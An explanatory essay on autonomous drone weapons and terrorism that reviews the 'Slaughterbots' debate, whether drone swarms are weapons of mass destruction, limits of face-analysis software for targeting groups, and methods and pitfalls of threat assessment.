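Paul Scharre, the defence analyst who criticised the 2017 film, had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. He agreed with Russell that people could build something like the film's drones. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he objected instead to the filmmakers' assumptions that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists,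 and that terrorists could coordinate large attacks. He called these assumptions "questionable, at best", and some of them "completely fanciful", in a passage that Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes.

Russell and three co-authors answered him in the same magazine in January 2018. Events since then have favoured neither side on every point.

#### Mass production

In *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, Russell, Aguirre and colleagues (2018) noted that an American company was already mass-producing Switchblade, a small armed drone for use against people. They expected an arms race to make such weapons smaller, cheaper and far more numerous, and they were right about the growth in numbers. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in the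 previous year and needed many more.

But Putin's total covers many kinds of drones, and he did not say that they selected their own targets. Scharre had doubted that governments would build tiny drones specifically for mass killing, and nothing suggests that any has. Even mass production of ordinary drones has been uneven. The same article reports that an American plan to deploy thousands of inexpensive drones had fallen short of expectations.

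#### Defences

Scharre argued that every military technology has a countermeasure and that chicken wire could stop the film's tiny drones. Russell and his co-authors replied with the example of the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. They wrote that few governments have had a better reason to find a defence, yet British countermeasures were no more than 1.5% effective after nine months.

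The comparison shows that a strong motive does not guarantee a quick solution, but night bombing in 1941 is weak evidence about small drones. Kallenborn cited an inventory of 537 counter-drone systems on the market and still considered their effectiveness uncertain. Russia has since adopted a strategy of overwhelming Ukraine's defences with nightly waves of cheap drones, which supports Russell's argument that numbers matter. Scharre was right that defences exist, but he gave less attention to who has them, and most civilians have none.

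#### Terrorist access

Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, but wrote that nothing could keep crude autonomous weapons from them because the underlying technology was "already too ubiquitous to stop". Russell and his co-authors were more worried about factory-made weapons. They estimated that Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion would probably have bought millions of them if they had been available on the black market.

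Islamic State was then governing millions of people, so its budget is a poor guide to what a terrorist cell could afford. No black market in autonomous drones is known. But Scharre's confidence in governments also looks misplaced, because some have deliberately supplied armed groups with drones, as Iran has with Hezbollah and the Houthis.

The Kargu drones in Libya followed a similar path. According to the World Economic Forum article, they reached non-state actors there despite an arms embargo. The fighters who used them supported Libya's internationally recognised government, so calling them non-state is debatable. Either way, the weapons came from an ally, not smugglers. A ban on manufacture would deal with that route as well as theft and resale, but better guards on army depots would not stop an ally from supplying weapons.

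#### Large, coordinated attacks

The attack on the Russian bases in Syria took place after Scharre's first article. In his final reply, published in February 2018, he took it into account and predicted that non-state groups would launch more and larger attacks of this kind, with greater autonomy and eventually with true swarming. He still thought it unlikely that the attacks would reach a scale at which anyone could reasonably call the drones weapons of mass destruction.

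The attacks have grown larger. Hamas used far more drones in its October 2023 raid than the Syrian rebels had, and in January 2024 the Houthis launched at least 18 drones and three missiles at American ships in the Red Sea, according to Kallenborn and Sullivan. Neither attack was a confirmed swarm. Ukraine's special forces used 117 small drones against five Russian airbases in June 2025, but Kallenborn and Sullivan judge that a non-state group would find such a complex operation "quite difficult". So far Scharre's forecast has been more accurate than the film's, although his predictions about autonomy and swarming have not yet come true.

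Scharre thought engineering would not settle the argument, because people can agree about what is technically feasible and still disagree about how institutions will react. His think tank, the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2018), published this point in an excerpt from his final reply. The supply of drones to armed groups supports his view, since it resulted from governments' decisions, which neither side had made central to its case.

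### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Russell considers it self-evident that a system is a weapon of mass destruction if someone can type a command, press "return" and wipe out a million people. Few would disagree if such a weapon existed, but it is harder to decide whether the term fits drones that so far exist only in much smaller numbers.

The term "weapon of mass destruction" has no settled meaning. One scholar counted 20 definitions within the US government. Some officials use it for a fixed list of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, while others go by the number of people a weapon can kill. Kallenborn instead asked why people treat these weapons differently from guns and bombs. He identified how much harm they do, the moral objection that they kill civilians indiscriminately, and the unusual ways they kill, such as by disease or radiation.

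Drone swarms would carry ordinary weapons, so they do not kill in an unusual way. He reasoned that a large enough swarm could do enough harm to pass any threshold. The moral objection applied only to armed swarms that were fully autonomous, because the software of 2020 could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. He concluded that these swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction and that swarms under human control should not.

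Kallenborn and Russell therefore reach the same label for nearly opposite reasons. Kallenborn relies partly on the software being unable to distinguish between people, whereas Russell fears "selective" weapons that can. The two views are compatible if they concern different distinctions. Drones that singled out one ethnic group would be selective in Russell's sense, but indiscriminate under the laws of war if they killed that group's civilians along with its fighters. However, software that was good at recognising soldiers would weaken Kallenborn's case but not Russell's.

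Size is the more practical objection. Kallenborn said in the podcast that a million drones might do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but could not come close to the largest hydrogen bombs. He said nuclear weapons should remain the greater concern. The largest military test he described in detail involved 103 small, unarmed American drones. *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also hedges, saying that swarms "could potentially" have that kind of impact.

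Kallenborn also doubted that the most advanced swarms, which might combine large vehicles on land, at sea and in the air, would spread beyond the stronger military powers. Russell replied that he was worried about large numbers of small devices, which could spread as Kalashnikovs have. This narrows their disagreement considerably, since small devices are what a terrorist group would most likely obtain.

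The "weapon of mass destruction" label has some legal consequences. Treaties on outer space and the seabed ban these weapons without defining them, so the bans would cover drone swarms if governments accepted the classification. The label matters less for terrorism because, as Kallenborn explained, American law enforcement already uses a much broader definition that includes explosives. An extremist's drone carrying one bomb could meet that definition, whether or not the drone was autonomous.

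### Compared with guns and vehicles

Terrorists already have simple ways to kill many people. Scharre compared home-made autonomous drones with the cars that attackers drive into crowds, and Kallenborn compared them with cars and kitchen knives. Death tolls from past attacks support the comparison. In 2016 a man drove a truck through a crowd in Nice, France, and killed 86 people. A gunman killed 69 on the Norwegian island of Utøya in 2011, and the Christchurch attacker shot dead 51. Each man carried out the killing alone. By contrast, the cartel drone attacks that researchers counted in Mexico over five years killed 77 people in total.

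Kallenborn and Sullivan therefore advise security officials to compare drones with the other weapons and methods open to an attacker, because "novel does not mean better". This is good advice for judging the next few years, but the comparison is less useful for judging what autonomous weapons might eventually do, because a new method can kill more people than earlier ones did. The hijackers of September 11, 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people, far more than died in any earlier hijacking. New methods can also fall short of what attackers hope for. Aum Shinrikyo's nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, fewer than many gunmen have killed.

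A better reason to be cautious about the old figures is that they come from attacks in which the number of killers limited the number of deaths, and autonomy would loosen that limit. In the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, it took tens of thousands of people to murder at least half a million Tutsi, many of whom were killed with machetes. Russell fears a weapon that would let a handful of people kill on that scale without persuading anyone else to join them.

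Russell has given two answers on how much autonomy would add for a group with only a few dozen drones. In 2017 he said that such a group might as well pilot the drones itself. In 2021 he put the toll of a typical terrorist bombing at 50 to 100 deaths and predicted that attacks with tens of autonomous weapons would raise it about tenfold, which would mean 500 to 1,000 deaths in one attack. He gave no calculation, and no drone attack by a non-state group has killed close to that many people. He still thought that killing a whole city or ethnic group would require mass production.

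## What changes when the target is a demographic group?

Death tolls, the usual measure for comparing drones with guns and vehicles, leave out much of the harm when attackers choose victims for their religion or ethnicity. An attack on a prime minister threatens one person and perhaps a government, but if someone attacks worshippers at a synagogue because they are Jewish, Jews in other cities have reason to fear that they are next. Some may stop going to services or hide their religious dress. A failed attack can have the same effect, even if it kills no one.

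In April 2026, after a series of arson attacks on Jewish sites in London that killed no one, Chief Rabbi Ephraim Mirvis warned of "a sustained campaign of violence and intimidation" against British Jews. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that a group that had claimed such attacks posted a video announcing that drones carrying dangerous substances would strike Israel's London embassy. Police said the embassy had not been attacked, but they closed nearby Kensington Gardens while officers examined discarded items, including two jars of powder. They found nothing harmful.

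There is little direct evidence on how far the fear of drones would drive people out of public life. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch argues, without measuring the effect, that the mere threat of autonomous weapons could frighten people away from protests, especially under abusive governments. A terrorist threat could similarly keep people away from a Pride parade or Friday prayers. Protesters can stay at home until the danger passes, but people targeted for being Black or Jewish can't easily shed the trait that makes them targets.

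A demographic group also has far more possible targets than a parliament or an army base, which is a single site with guards and a fence. A religious minority may have hundreds of places of worship, schools, charities and shops, most of them open to anyone. An assessor can be fairly confident that someone will attack a minority somewhere in the country this year and still not know which building to guard. New York's police commissioner said that officers had helped to secure a Manhattan synagogue when the threat to it rose, but they could do so because they had learned of a plot against that particular building.

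### The charges of November 2026

Extremists who try to kill members of a demographic group have so far relied mostly on weapons other than drones, and the largest recent case also involves older methods. The Christchurch gunman used a drone only for reconnaissance, and the teenager accused of planning a drone attack on Phoenix Pride never carried one out.

On November 10, 2026, US prosecutors charged three men over nearly 20 attacks and attempted attacks in Europe and the United States, many of them against Jewish communities. The defendants are Mohammad Baqer Saad Dawood al-Saadi, Mohsen Mohajeri and Mohammed Ali al-Hassani, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Iranian-Backed Operatives Indicted For Their Roles In Nearly 20 Terrorist Attacks* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the men worked for Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and for Kataib Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed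 militia in Iraq. A previously unknown group, Harakat Ashab al-Yamin al-Islamia, claimed 18 attacks in Europe in the spring of 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US charges three Iran-backed operatives over attacks on Jews in Europe* reports that seven took place in the United Kingdom, more than in any other European country.

No court has yet tested these allegations. Only al-Saadi is in custody, and he pleaded not guilty in June to the earlier charges against him, according to ABC News' *US charges 3 men with plotting terror attacks* (2026).

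The attackers allegedly used arson, explosives and, in one case, a knife. In March someone burned four ambulances belonging to a Jewish charity in Golders Green, a largely Jewish suburb of London. On April 29 a man with a knife attacked two Jewish men on a street there. The group claimed both attacks, according to *Harakat Ashab al-Yamin al-Islamia* (Adarlo, 2026). Prosecutors also cite a fire at a synagogue in Skopje, North Macedonia. During an attack on a London synagogue, al-Hassani allegedly gave orders by video call while the person on the call lit a home-made bomb and threw it at a building.

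Not every target was Jewish. The US Department of Justice's *Iraqi National Arrested And Charged With Providing Material Support*, which announced the first charges in May, lists an attack with explosives on an American bank in Amsterdam. The November charges added an alleged plot against RAF Fairford, a British air base that American bombers were using. Police stopped three vans near the base, each carrying an oil drum, and prosecutors said two of the drums held petrol, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Iranian mastermind behind arson attacks on London Jews organised RAF airbase plot* (2026). Iran denies involvement in that incident.

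A lack of drones probably doesn't fully explain these choices, since Iran has supplied drones to Hezbollah and the Houthis. Getting an armed drone and a trained pilot into London is much harder than paying someone there to start a fire. But the simpler method depends on recruits, who may turn out to be police. In April, prosecutors say, al-Saadi sent photographs and maps of a New York synagogue and of Jewish institutions in Los Angeles and Scottsdale, Arizona, to an undercover officer he believed would attack them. Drones would reduce this risk only if the network could launch them without finding new local helpers.

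In all these cases the attackers, or those directing them, could find members of the group by going to a known address or neighbourhood. Software that recognises people would matter only if an attacker wanted to pick out members of a group from among other people.

### Which traits could software recognise?

NIST, the US standards institute that tests commercial face software, distinguishes face recognition from face analysis. Face recognition concerns identity, such as whether two photographs show the same person. Face analysis estimates something about the person in a single photograph, such as age. A drone that targeted members of a demographic group would need face analysis, so good results in face recognition are weak evidence that such a weapon would work.

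#### Sex and age

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known audit of face analysis, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that labelled faces as male or female. According to Human Rights Watch's summary, each program misclassified at most 0.8% of light-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was above 20% in one program and above 34% in the other two. The researchers sorted the faces by skin colour themselves, so the audit did not test whether software could identify anyone's ethnicity.

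A 2019 follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies named in the audit had greatly narrowed the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). Quoting the 34% figure as if it described current software therefore overstates the problem.

Age estimation is improving too. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average error and differences between groups were both falling among the newest programs submitted to NIST for testing. But NIST has also found that accuracy depends on image quality and on the person's gender, age and region of birth.

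Russell's warning is therefore most plausible for sex and age. Software could roughly attempt his example of killing every man and boy aged 12 to 60, though it would misjudge many people near the age limits. His claim that a swarm could kill everyone of a given ethnicity or religion requires much more.

#### Ethnicity

Skin colour is a poor guide to ethnicity. People from the same ethnic group can have very different complexions, and enemies in an ethnic conflict often look alike. The killers in the Rwandan genocide had lived among their victims all their lives, but they did not rely on appearance alone. Militiamen at roadblocks checked identity cards, which recorded whether the holder was Hutu or Tutsi.

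The image collections that developers use also contain few dark-skinned faces. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) describes an audit of several widely used sets of face photographs, which used a ten-step skin-tone scale. None of the sets had a significant share of the five darkest tones, including those that researchers built specifically to test software for fairness. A program trained on few dark-skinned faces is likely to make more mistakes about them, and tests that use the same photographs may not reveal the problem.

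NIST's latest results are about identity, but they show that differences between groups remain. In 2019 NIST reported that rates of false positives, in which software wrongly matches photographs of two different people, often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Some programs did much better, and NIST found that the fairest in searches of a large database were also among the most accurate.

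NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives newer figures, last updated in March 2025. NIST sets each program to wrongly match about three in every 100,000 pairs of different people overall, then compares the rates for women and men, five age groups and five regions of birth. The photographs are high-quality, front-facing portraits, and both people in each pair have the same sex, age group and region of birth. False match rates still vary between groups, mainly because some faces are alike and partly because developers may have trained a program on too few faces from some groups.

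Poor images cause another kind of mistake, in which the software fails to match two photographs of the same person. According to NIST, this can happen because of bad lighting or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. Images from a drone would usually be worse, because its camera looks down at people who are moving, turned away or partly out of sight.

Face recognition can also make more obvious mistakes in ordinary use than its test scores suggest. By March 2026, US police had wrongly arrested at least nine people after face recognition errors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of them, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant, although the carjacking suspect in the surveillance footage was visibly not pregnant.

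#### Religion, sexuality and disability

Religion is a matter of belief, upbringing and community, none of which changes a person's face. Software could look for clothing such as a headscarf or a skullcap, but many believers wear nothing distinctive and some people wear similar clothes for other reasons.

Human attackers misread clothing as well. Four days after the September 11 attacks, a man in Mesa, Arizona, shot and killed Balbir Singh Sodhi, a Sikh, outside the gas station Sodhi owned. The killer took Sodhi's turban and beard as signs that he was an Arab or a Muslim.

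Sexuality has no reliable outward sign either. Disability is sometimes visible, but Human Rights Watch notes that it covers a wide range of conditions, can change over time and may arise only in certain surroundings. It therefore does not fit a yes-or-no label. The organisation also cites research in which face analysis software misclassified transgender and non-binary people more often.

### Why a 90% success rate would still be mostly wrong

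Even software that is usually right could select mostly the wrong people if the group is a small part of the crowd. In a hypothetical square of 1,000 people, 50 belong to the group, and a program classifies members and non-members correctly 90% of the time. It would correctly identify 45 members but also mistake 95 non-members for members.

The program flags 45 of the 50 members, but it also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 people (10%). About two thirds of the 140 people it flags are therefore outside the group.

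The result depends heavily on the program's accuracy and the group's share of the crowd. If the program were right 99% of the time, it would flag about 50 members and 10 others, so only about one in six people flagged would be outside the group. If the group made up half the crowd, even the 90% program would flag 450 members and only 50 others. But as the group's share grows, an attacker has less need of software. At a service where almost everyone is a member, even an indiscriminate attack would hit few others. Recognition software would therefore change an attack most in mixed crowds, where its mistakes are most common.

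No published test gives a realistic success rate for recognising a person's religion or ethnic group from a drone. The 90% figure is invented and may well be too high.

These errors would matter a great deal to an army trying to obey the laws of war, but they would not necessarily deter a terrorist. In the invented crowd, members of the group make up 5% of all the people and almost a third of those flagged. An attacker who did not care about bystanders might consider that good enough. He might also be motivated by propaganda, since he could claim to have attacked the group whoever the victims were. The software would then have helped him kill and frighten people even though it identified them poorly.

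Bad recognition makes the selective massacre that Russell described much less likely, but it does not make demographic attacks by autonomous drones impossible. The drones could still kill some members of the targeted group along with many other people.

### What human rights organisations want

Campaigners fear both biased software and deliberate targeting. Human Rights Watch writes mostly about bias. It argues that people of colour would be at higher risk of being misidentified and killed by a weapon, and that software trained on military records, in which most fighters are men, could mistake male civilians for combatants. In both cases, soldiers or police would be hitting people they did not mean to target. A terrorist who wants to kill members of a minority would choose victims because they belong to that group.

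Training software on more varied faces should reduce the errors that Human Rights Watch describes, but it could also make deliberate targeting more accurate. Human Rights Watch wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, even if they never make a mistake. It objects to selecting people by stand-ins such as their weight, heat or sound, which it says reduces human beings to data points. Terrorists would ignore the ban, so it would help against them only if it kept the weapons out of production.

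An essay from the London think tank Chatham House, also about governments, warns that police forces and armies could explain away racist killings as "machine error", with no footage of an officer to contradict them. The argument applies less well to terrorists who want credit for their attacks. Prosecutors say that al-Saadi, for example, published videos of the attacks in Europe. The argument is more relevant to armed groups that deny killing civilians, as the Arakan Army did over the deaths of Rohingya. If such a group used autonomous drones, it could blame the software as well as its enemies.

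Human Rights Watch's legal case for protecting minorities extends to terrorism. It cites the international convention against racial discrimination, which requires states to protect people from violence "whether inflicted by government officials or by any individual group or institution". That duty applies whatever weapon the attacker uses, including a drone. Protection should also cover people whom an attacker or his software might mistake for members of the targeted group, such as Sikhs when the attacker is looking for Muslims.

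## How is the threat assessed?

Analysts try to work out who might attack, whether they could do it, how exposed the likely targets are and how many people would probably be hurt. They should also say how sure they are. Their advice helps governments that accept a duty to protect minorities decide how many guards to pay for and where to post them. Most published work covers broader subjects than autonomous drone attacks on demographic groups, so analysts who use it have to adapt its conclusions.

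### Defining the scenario

"Drone terrorism" is too vague to assess, so an analyst has to specify the attacker, weapon, victims, place and period. The forecast "A lone extremist will attack a place of worship in Britain with a piloted drone within two years" is precise enough to be proved right or wrong. The probability would be different for a militia in a civil war, or for a drone that had to pick out its own victims.

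Adding a condition to a scenario can't make it more likely. Autonomous drone attacks on a religious minority, for example, can't be more probable than drone attacks in general, because they are only one kind of drone attack. But people often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, which is a good reason not to treat the film "Slaughterbots" as a guide to probability.

Two published assessments define the threat very differently. Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022), in *A Plague of Locusts*, study terrorists' use of several drones at once, whether or not the drones coordinate. Kempkey and colleagues study catastrophic terrorism by any method and ask whether wars other than those between great powers make it worse. A drone attack that killed ten people at a mosque would fit the first definition if the attackers used more than one drone, but would probably be too small for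 the second.

### Intent

Many extremists want to kill members of demographic groups, and some go to war zones to prepare. In 2016 Ukraine's security service arrested Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist who had tried to buy guns and explosives there. According to Kempkey and colleagues, he had planned 15 attacks during that summer's European football championship, on targets that included mosques and synagogues. A Ukrainian court convicted him in 2018.

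Kallenborn and his co-authors Ackerman and Bleek, who both study terrorists' use of unusual weapons, treat the threat as a function of motivation and capability. A group may want to kill people without wanting to use a drone to do it. In *Swarming Terror* (2022), a shorter version of their argument, they ask why a group would accept the small loads of affordable drones when it could use a truck bomb, as the Oklahoma City bombers did in 1995.

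Terrorists are also more cautious about new technology than many people assume. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 CSIS brief by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian, explains why. Most groups are short of money and under pressure from police or armies, and a failed experiment can expose their members. Groups therefore tend to stick with methods that work. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

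Some groups have armed drones but hold back from using them. By one estimate, the Taliban carried out only seven drone attacks in the period before American troops left Afghanistan in 2021. Its leaders reportedly stopped a planned strike on American soldiers after the US government complained to the group's office in Qatar. Peter Bergen and David Sterman describe this case in a chapter of *25 Years After 9/11*, edited by Clarke and Broekaert (2026), and argue that a group's strategy and political situation help explain when it takes up drones.

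Attackers who target a demographic group may have fewer reasons for restraint. Kempkey and colleagues point out that terrorist groups with close ties to local people risk losing recruits and money if they kill indiscriminately. That risk is smaller when the group's supporters also hate the targeted minority, and a lone extremist may have no supporters to lose.

### Capability

Terrorists can get drones more easily than they can fly many at once, according to Kallenborn and colleagues. A terrorist could buy 50, but most cells have only a handful of members to fly them. The researchers cite an estimate that a person becomes much less able to achieve an aim when flying more than about four drones at once.

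They also warn of "mass discriminatory terrorism", in which drones with face recognition kill many chosen people and few bystanders. Their example is an attack on particular members of Congress, not on a demographic group. Attacking a demographic group would require face analysis, which sorts strangers into groups, rather than face recognition.

Assessments of capability go out of date quickly, so analysts need a way to follow changes. Don Rassler, who studies terrorist innovation at the US Military Academy, groups these changes under speed, range and scale. Speed includes how fast an operator can make decisions as well as how fast the drone flies. Range includes the distance from which someone can control the drone, and scale includes how many drones a group can afford and how many it can use at once. In his chapter of Clarke and Broekaert's collection, Rassler draws on research into the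 war in Ukraine to argue that commercial technology keeps making all three easier for extremists to obtain. Falling prices and simpler controls help with all of them.

When a new product or battlefield technique appears, an analyst can ask which of these it improves, how much more harm it would allow and whether defenders would expect it. Rassler's example of surprise is Islamic State's use of armed commercial drones. Counterterrorism officials generally failed to foresee it, despite warnings such as Rezwan Ferdaus's 2011 plot against the Pentagon, and the United States and its local partners were poorly prepared when the drones appeared.

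None of the three covers how accurately software recognises people, and that accuracy matters in an attack that selects victims from a mixed crowd. Greater speed and range do not improve a drone's ability to distinguish between groups, such as Sikhs and Muslims.

### Exposure

Published assessments of exposure concentrate on governments and infrastructure. Kallenborn and colleagues want better defences for airports, critical infrastructure and heads of state. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, considers American cities, infrastructure and military bases inadequately defended against drones (*Twenty-Five Years After 9/11, the United States Is Unprepared*). Neither list mentions places of worship or Pride parades. An assessment of the danger to a minority would have to cover its own buildings and events, including how many people gather outdoors and whether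 anyone nearby could spot a drone and warn them.

Hoffman supports his concern with figures on unauthorised flights. American authorities recorded more than 400 illegal drone flights over airports in the first three months of 2025, 350 incursions at more than 100 military bases, and about 150 drones a day crossing the Mexican border in the first half of that year. These figures show how often drones enter places they should not, but they are much weaker evidence about terrorism, because the pilots could be careless hobbyists or, at the border, smugglers.

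Exposure also depends on how hard the authorities look for attackers. In December 2025, an Islamic State-inspired attack on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney was the deadliest jihadi attack in Australia's history. According to a report that Rassler quotes, the country's intelligence agencies had by then cut counterterrorism to its smallest share of their funding since September 11, 2001. More money might not have prevented the attack, but a lower budget can leave a community more exposed even if its buildings have the same guards as before.

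### Estimating the consequences

Kempkey and colleagues combine these judgements in a formula that is standard in risk assessment:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often someone attempts an attack. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the average harm a successful attempt causes. Intent mostly affects the attempt rate, while capability and exposure mostly affect the success rate and severity.

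An invented example shows how the formula works. Suppose that in one country extremists attempt a drone attack on a demographic group once every two years, or 0.5 times a year. One attempt in five succeeds, and a successful attack kills five people:

0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.5 expected deaths a year

This is an average over many years. A successful attack would happen about once a decade, so in most years nobody would die.

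Now suppose that autonomy multiplies the number of attempts by 1.2, the success rate by 1.5 and the deaths per successful attack by 3. These numbers are also invented:

0.6 × 0.3 × 15 = 2.7 expected deaths a year

No factor more than triples, but expected deaths rise more than fivefold because the factors are multiplied together. In reality, one factor could also fall as another rises. If drones became easy enough to use that they attracted unskilled attackers, attempts might double while the success rate halved, and expected deaths would stay the same. Byman writes in Clarke and Broekaert's collection that people merely inspired by a group are generally less deadly and more likely to fail than those it has trained.

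The assumption about rare, very large attacks can matter as much as any of these changes. Go back to the first case and suppose that 1% of successful attacks kill 500 people, while the other 99% still kill five. The average successful attack now kills almost ten:

(0.99 × 5) + (0.01 × 500) = 9.95 deaths

0.5 × 0.2 × 9.95 = about 1.0 expected deaths a year

Including an attack that kills 500 people, which would happen about once in a thousand years, doubles the expected deaths. This assumes that 1% of successful attacks are that large. If 2% were, the total would be about 1.5 deaths a year. No record of past drone attacks is long enough for an analyst to determine whether the right share is zero, 1% or 2%. The 500 deaths are the low end of the toll that Russell predicted in 2021 for an attack with tens of autonomous weapons, so analysts who agree about every past attack could reach very different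 totals depending on whether they believe him.

It is therefore better to report ordinary attacks and rare disasters separately than to give only their sum. The formula also counts only the harm the analyst includes under severity, so a figure based on deaths alone leaves out the fear an attack spreads.

### Stating confidence

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different readers. The UK government deals with this by giving its intelligence analysts a probability yardstick, which ties each term to a range:

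| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

On the yardstick, "realistic possibility" means almost even odds. It is the easiest term to misread, because in ordinary speech it might describe anything that could plausibly happen.

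Confidence is separate from probability because it concerns the quality of the evidence. After watching a group for years, an analyst might judge with high confidence that an attack is unlikely. If almost nothing is known about the group, the analyst might make the same judgement with low confidence, and one new report could change it completely.

Kempkey and colleagues use the yardstick's terms to judge how three pathways could affect catastrophic terrorism. They do not put numbers into their formula. Instead, they judge whether each factor will increase, both in the near term and later, as AI becomes more capable:

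| Pathway | More attempts? | Higher success rate? | Greater severity? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and weapons spread from war zones | Unlikely, both now and later | Likely or probable now, highly likely later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Moderate |
| AI helps with planning | Realistic possibility now, likely or probable later | Realistic possibility now, likely or probable later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Moderate |
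| AI helps groups work together | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Low |

Skills learned in war zones mainly raise the success rate of attacks, because training makes people better at attacking without giving them a new reason to do it. Kempkey and colleagues cite Thomas Hegghammer, who found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came back to take part in a plot at home. Plots that involved these veterans were more likely to kill people.

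Severity could rise if more advanced technology spreads the same way. One candidate is the software Ukrainian units were routinely using by 2025, which let a group of drones coordinate a strike after one operator had chosen the target.

Those assessing the threat expect planning help from chatbots to widen the pool of people who can attempt an attack, since a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and a manual can't. Attackers would still have to obtain materials and avoid being caught, which limits severity. Cooperation between groups is the most speculative pathway. It depends on trust, which Iran took four decades to build with its allies, and there are no known cases of AI enabling groups to cooperate when they couldn't before.

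The researchers judge it "likely or probable" that more wars of this kind would increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. They warn that their judgements concern the direction of a change, not its size. In the invented example, a rise in the success rate from 20% to 21% would make "highly likely to increase" correct but raise expected deaths only from 0.5 to 0.525 a year. They also acknowledge that the yardstick's designers intended it for events that either happen or don't, so it fits awkwardly with quantities that change gradually. All their judgements assume that armed groups will get access to capable enough AI, but they do not try to predict when.

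Their conclusion gives some reason to expect more danger from groups with battlefield experience. A police force can't use it to determine how much more, or whether the victims would belong to a particular minority.

### How assessments go wrong

#### Confusing capability with intent

Analysts can underestimate or overestimate a group's intent to attack. In December 2009 a man trained by al-Qaeda's affiliate in Yemen tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. American intelligence had regarded the affiliate as a regional threat, and a senior analyst later admitted, "What we missed was the intent piece." Rassler describes this case in Clarke and Broekaert's collection. Byman, in his own chapter, writes that the United States often made the opposite error after September 11, assuming that armed groups with local aims also wanted to attack Americans.

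Flying drones does not by itself make a group a potential attacker of civilians. West African insurgents have shown that they can hit army bases from the air, but that ability is not evidence of whom they want to kill next. An extremist who writes about murdering Jews or Muslims has made his intent clear but may show no sign of being able to use a drone.

#### Counting one trend twice

The war in Ukraine has made drones cheaper, trained more pilots and encouraged better software. An analyst who adds a separate increase in risk for each of these may be counting much the same development several times. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own work, because the spread of AI contributes to more than one of their pathways. They also note that pathways can reinforce each other, in which case treating them separately underestimates the total risk. They do not estimate which error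 is larger.

#### Reasoning from the worst case

In 2004 the Harvard scholar Graham Allison estimated a more than 50% chance that terrorists would set off a nuclear bomb in the United States within ten years. Byman cites this as one of many forecasts that treated the September 11 attacks as the start of a trend. The political scientist John Mueller had suggested in 2002 that the attacks might be an exception, and no terrorist attack in the West has since come close to their death toll.

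Byman also recalls Vice President Dick Cheney's view that if there was a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty. In the invented drone example, 1% of successful attacks kill 500 people. Following Cheney's reasoning would mean assuming that all of them do, which would raise expected deaths from about one a year to 50. Preparing for a rare disaster can be sensible, but the budget should reflect how rare it is.

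#### Missing plots that left no record

Terrorists hide their plans, so police and intelligence agencies see only parts of them. Some plotters give up before anyone notices them, and others may practise with drones without investigators ever finding out. A list of known plots therefore depends partly on where the authorities looked.

The list can also make the danger look too large. Byman describes an FBI case in Newburgh, New York, in which an informant did much to inspire, plan and finance the plot. The judge noted that the men had never seriously contemplated it before. Counting such a case as an ordinary attempt would inflate the attempt rate. A disrupted plot is also evidence that policing works. Byman says officials and outside experts, himself included, gave this too little weight in the years after 2001.

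### Calm and alarm in 2026

The CSIS brief is among the less alarming recent assessments. Byman and Subrahmanian conclude that AI is "unlikely to transform terrorism overnight". They expect small improvements to accumulate, mostly in propaganda, recruitment, fraud and support for planning, and think less skilled attackers will become modestly more competent. They warn against technological determinism, the belief that a new technology will lead to a certain kind of violence regardless of the politics and grievances behind it. They also expect AI to help governments find terrorists, but worry about the harm to privacy and civil liberties.

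Other experts sounded more alarmed. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) reported on September 10, the day before the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, that analysts thought jihadists could no longer mount operations that sophisticated, but that advanced technologies now posed equally dangerous threats. Hoffman calls drones the "most pressing threat" from terrorists and hostile actors today, and arguably of the past quarter century.

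Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are assessing different things. Byman and Subrahmanian write about AI and say little about drones. Hoffman warns mainly about drones, most of which have pilots, and about America's weak defences against them. On AI, he too mentions propaganda and recruitment, and he expects governments to use it better than terrorists will. The spread of piloted drones supports his concern, but no autonomous attack by a non-state group has been confirmed, which supports the calmer view of AI.

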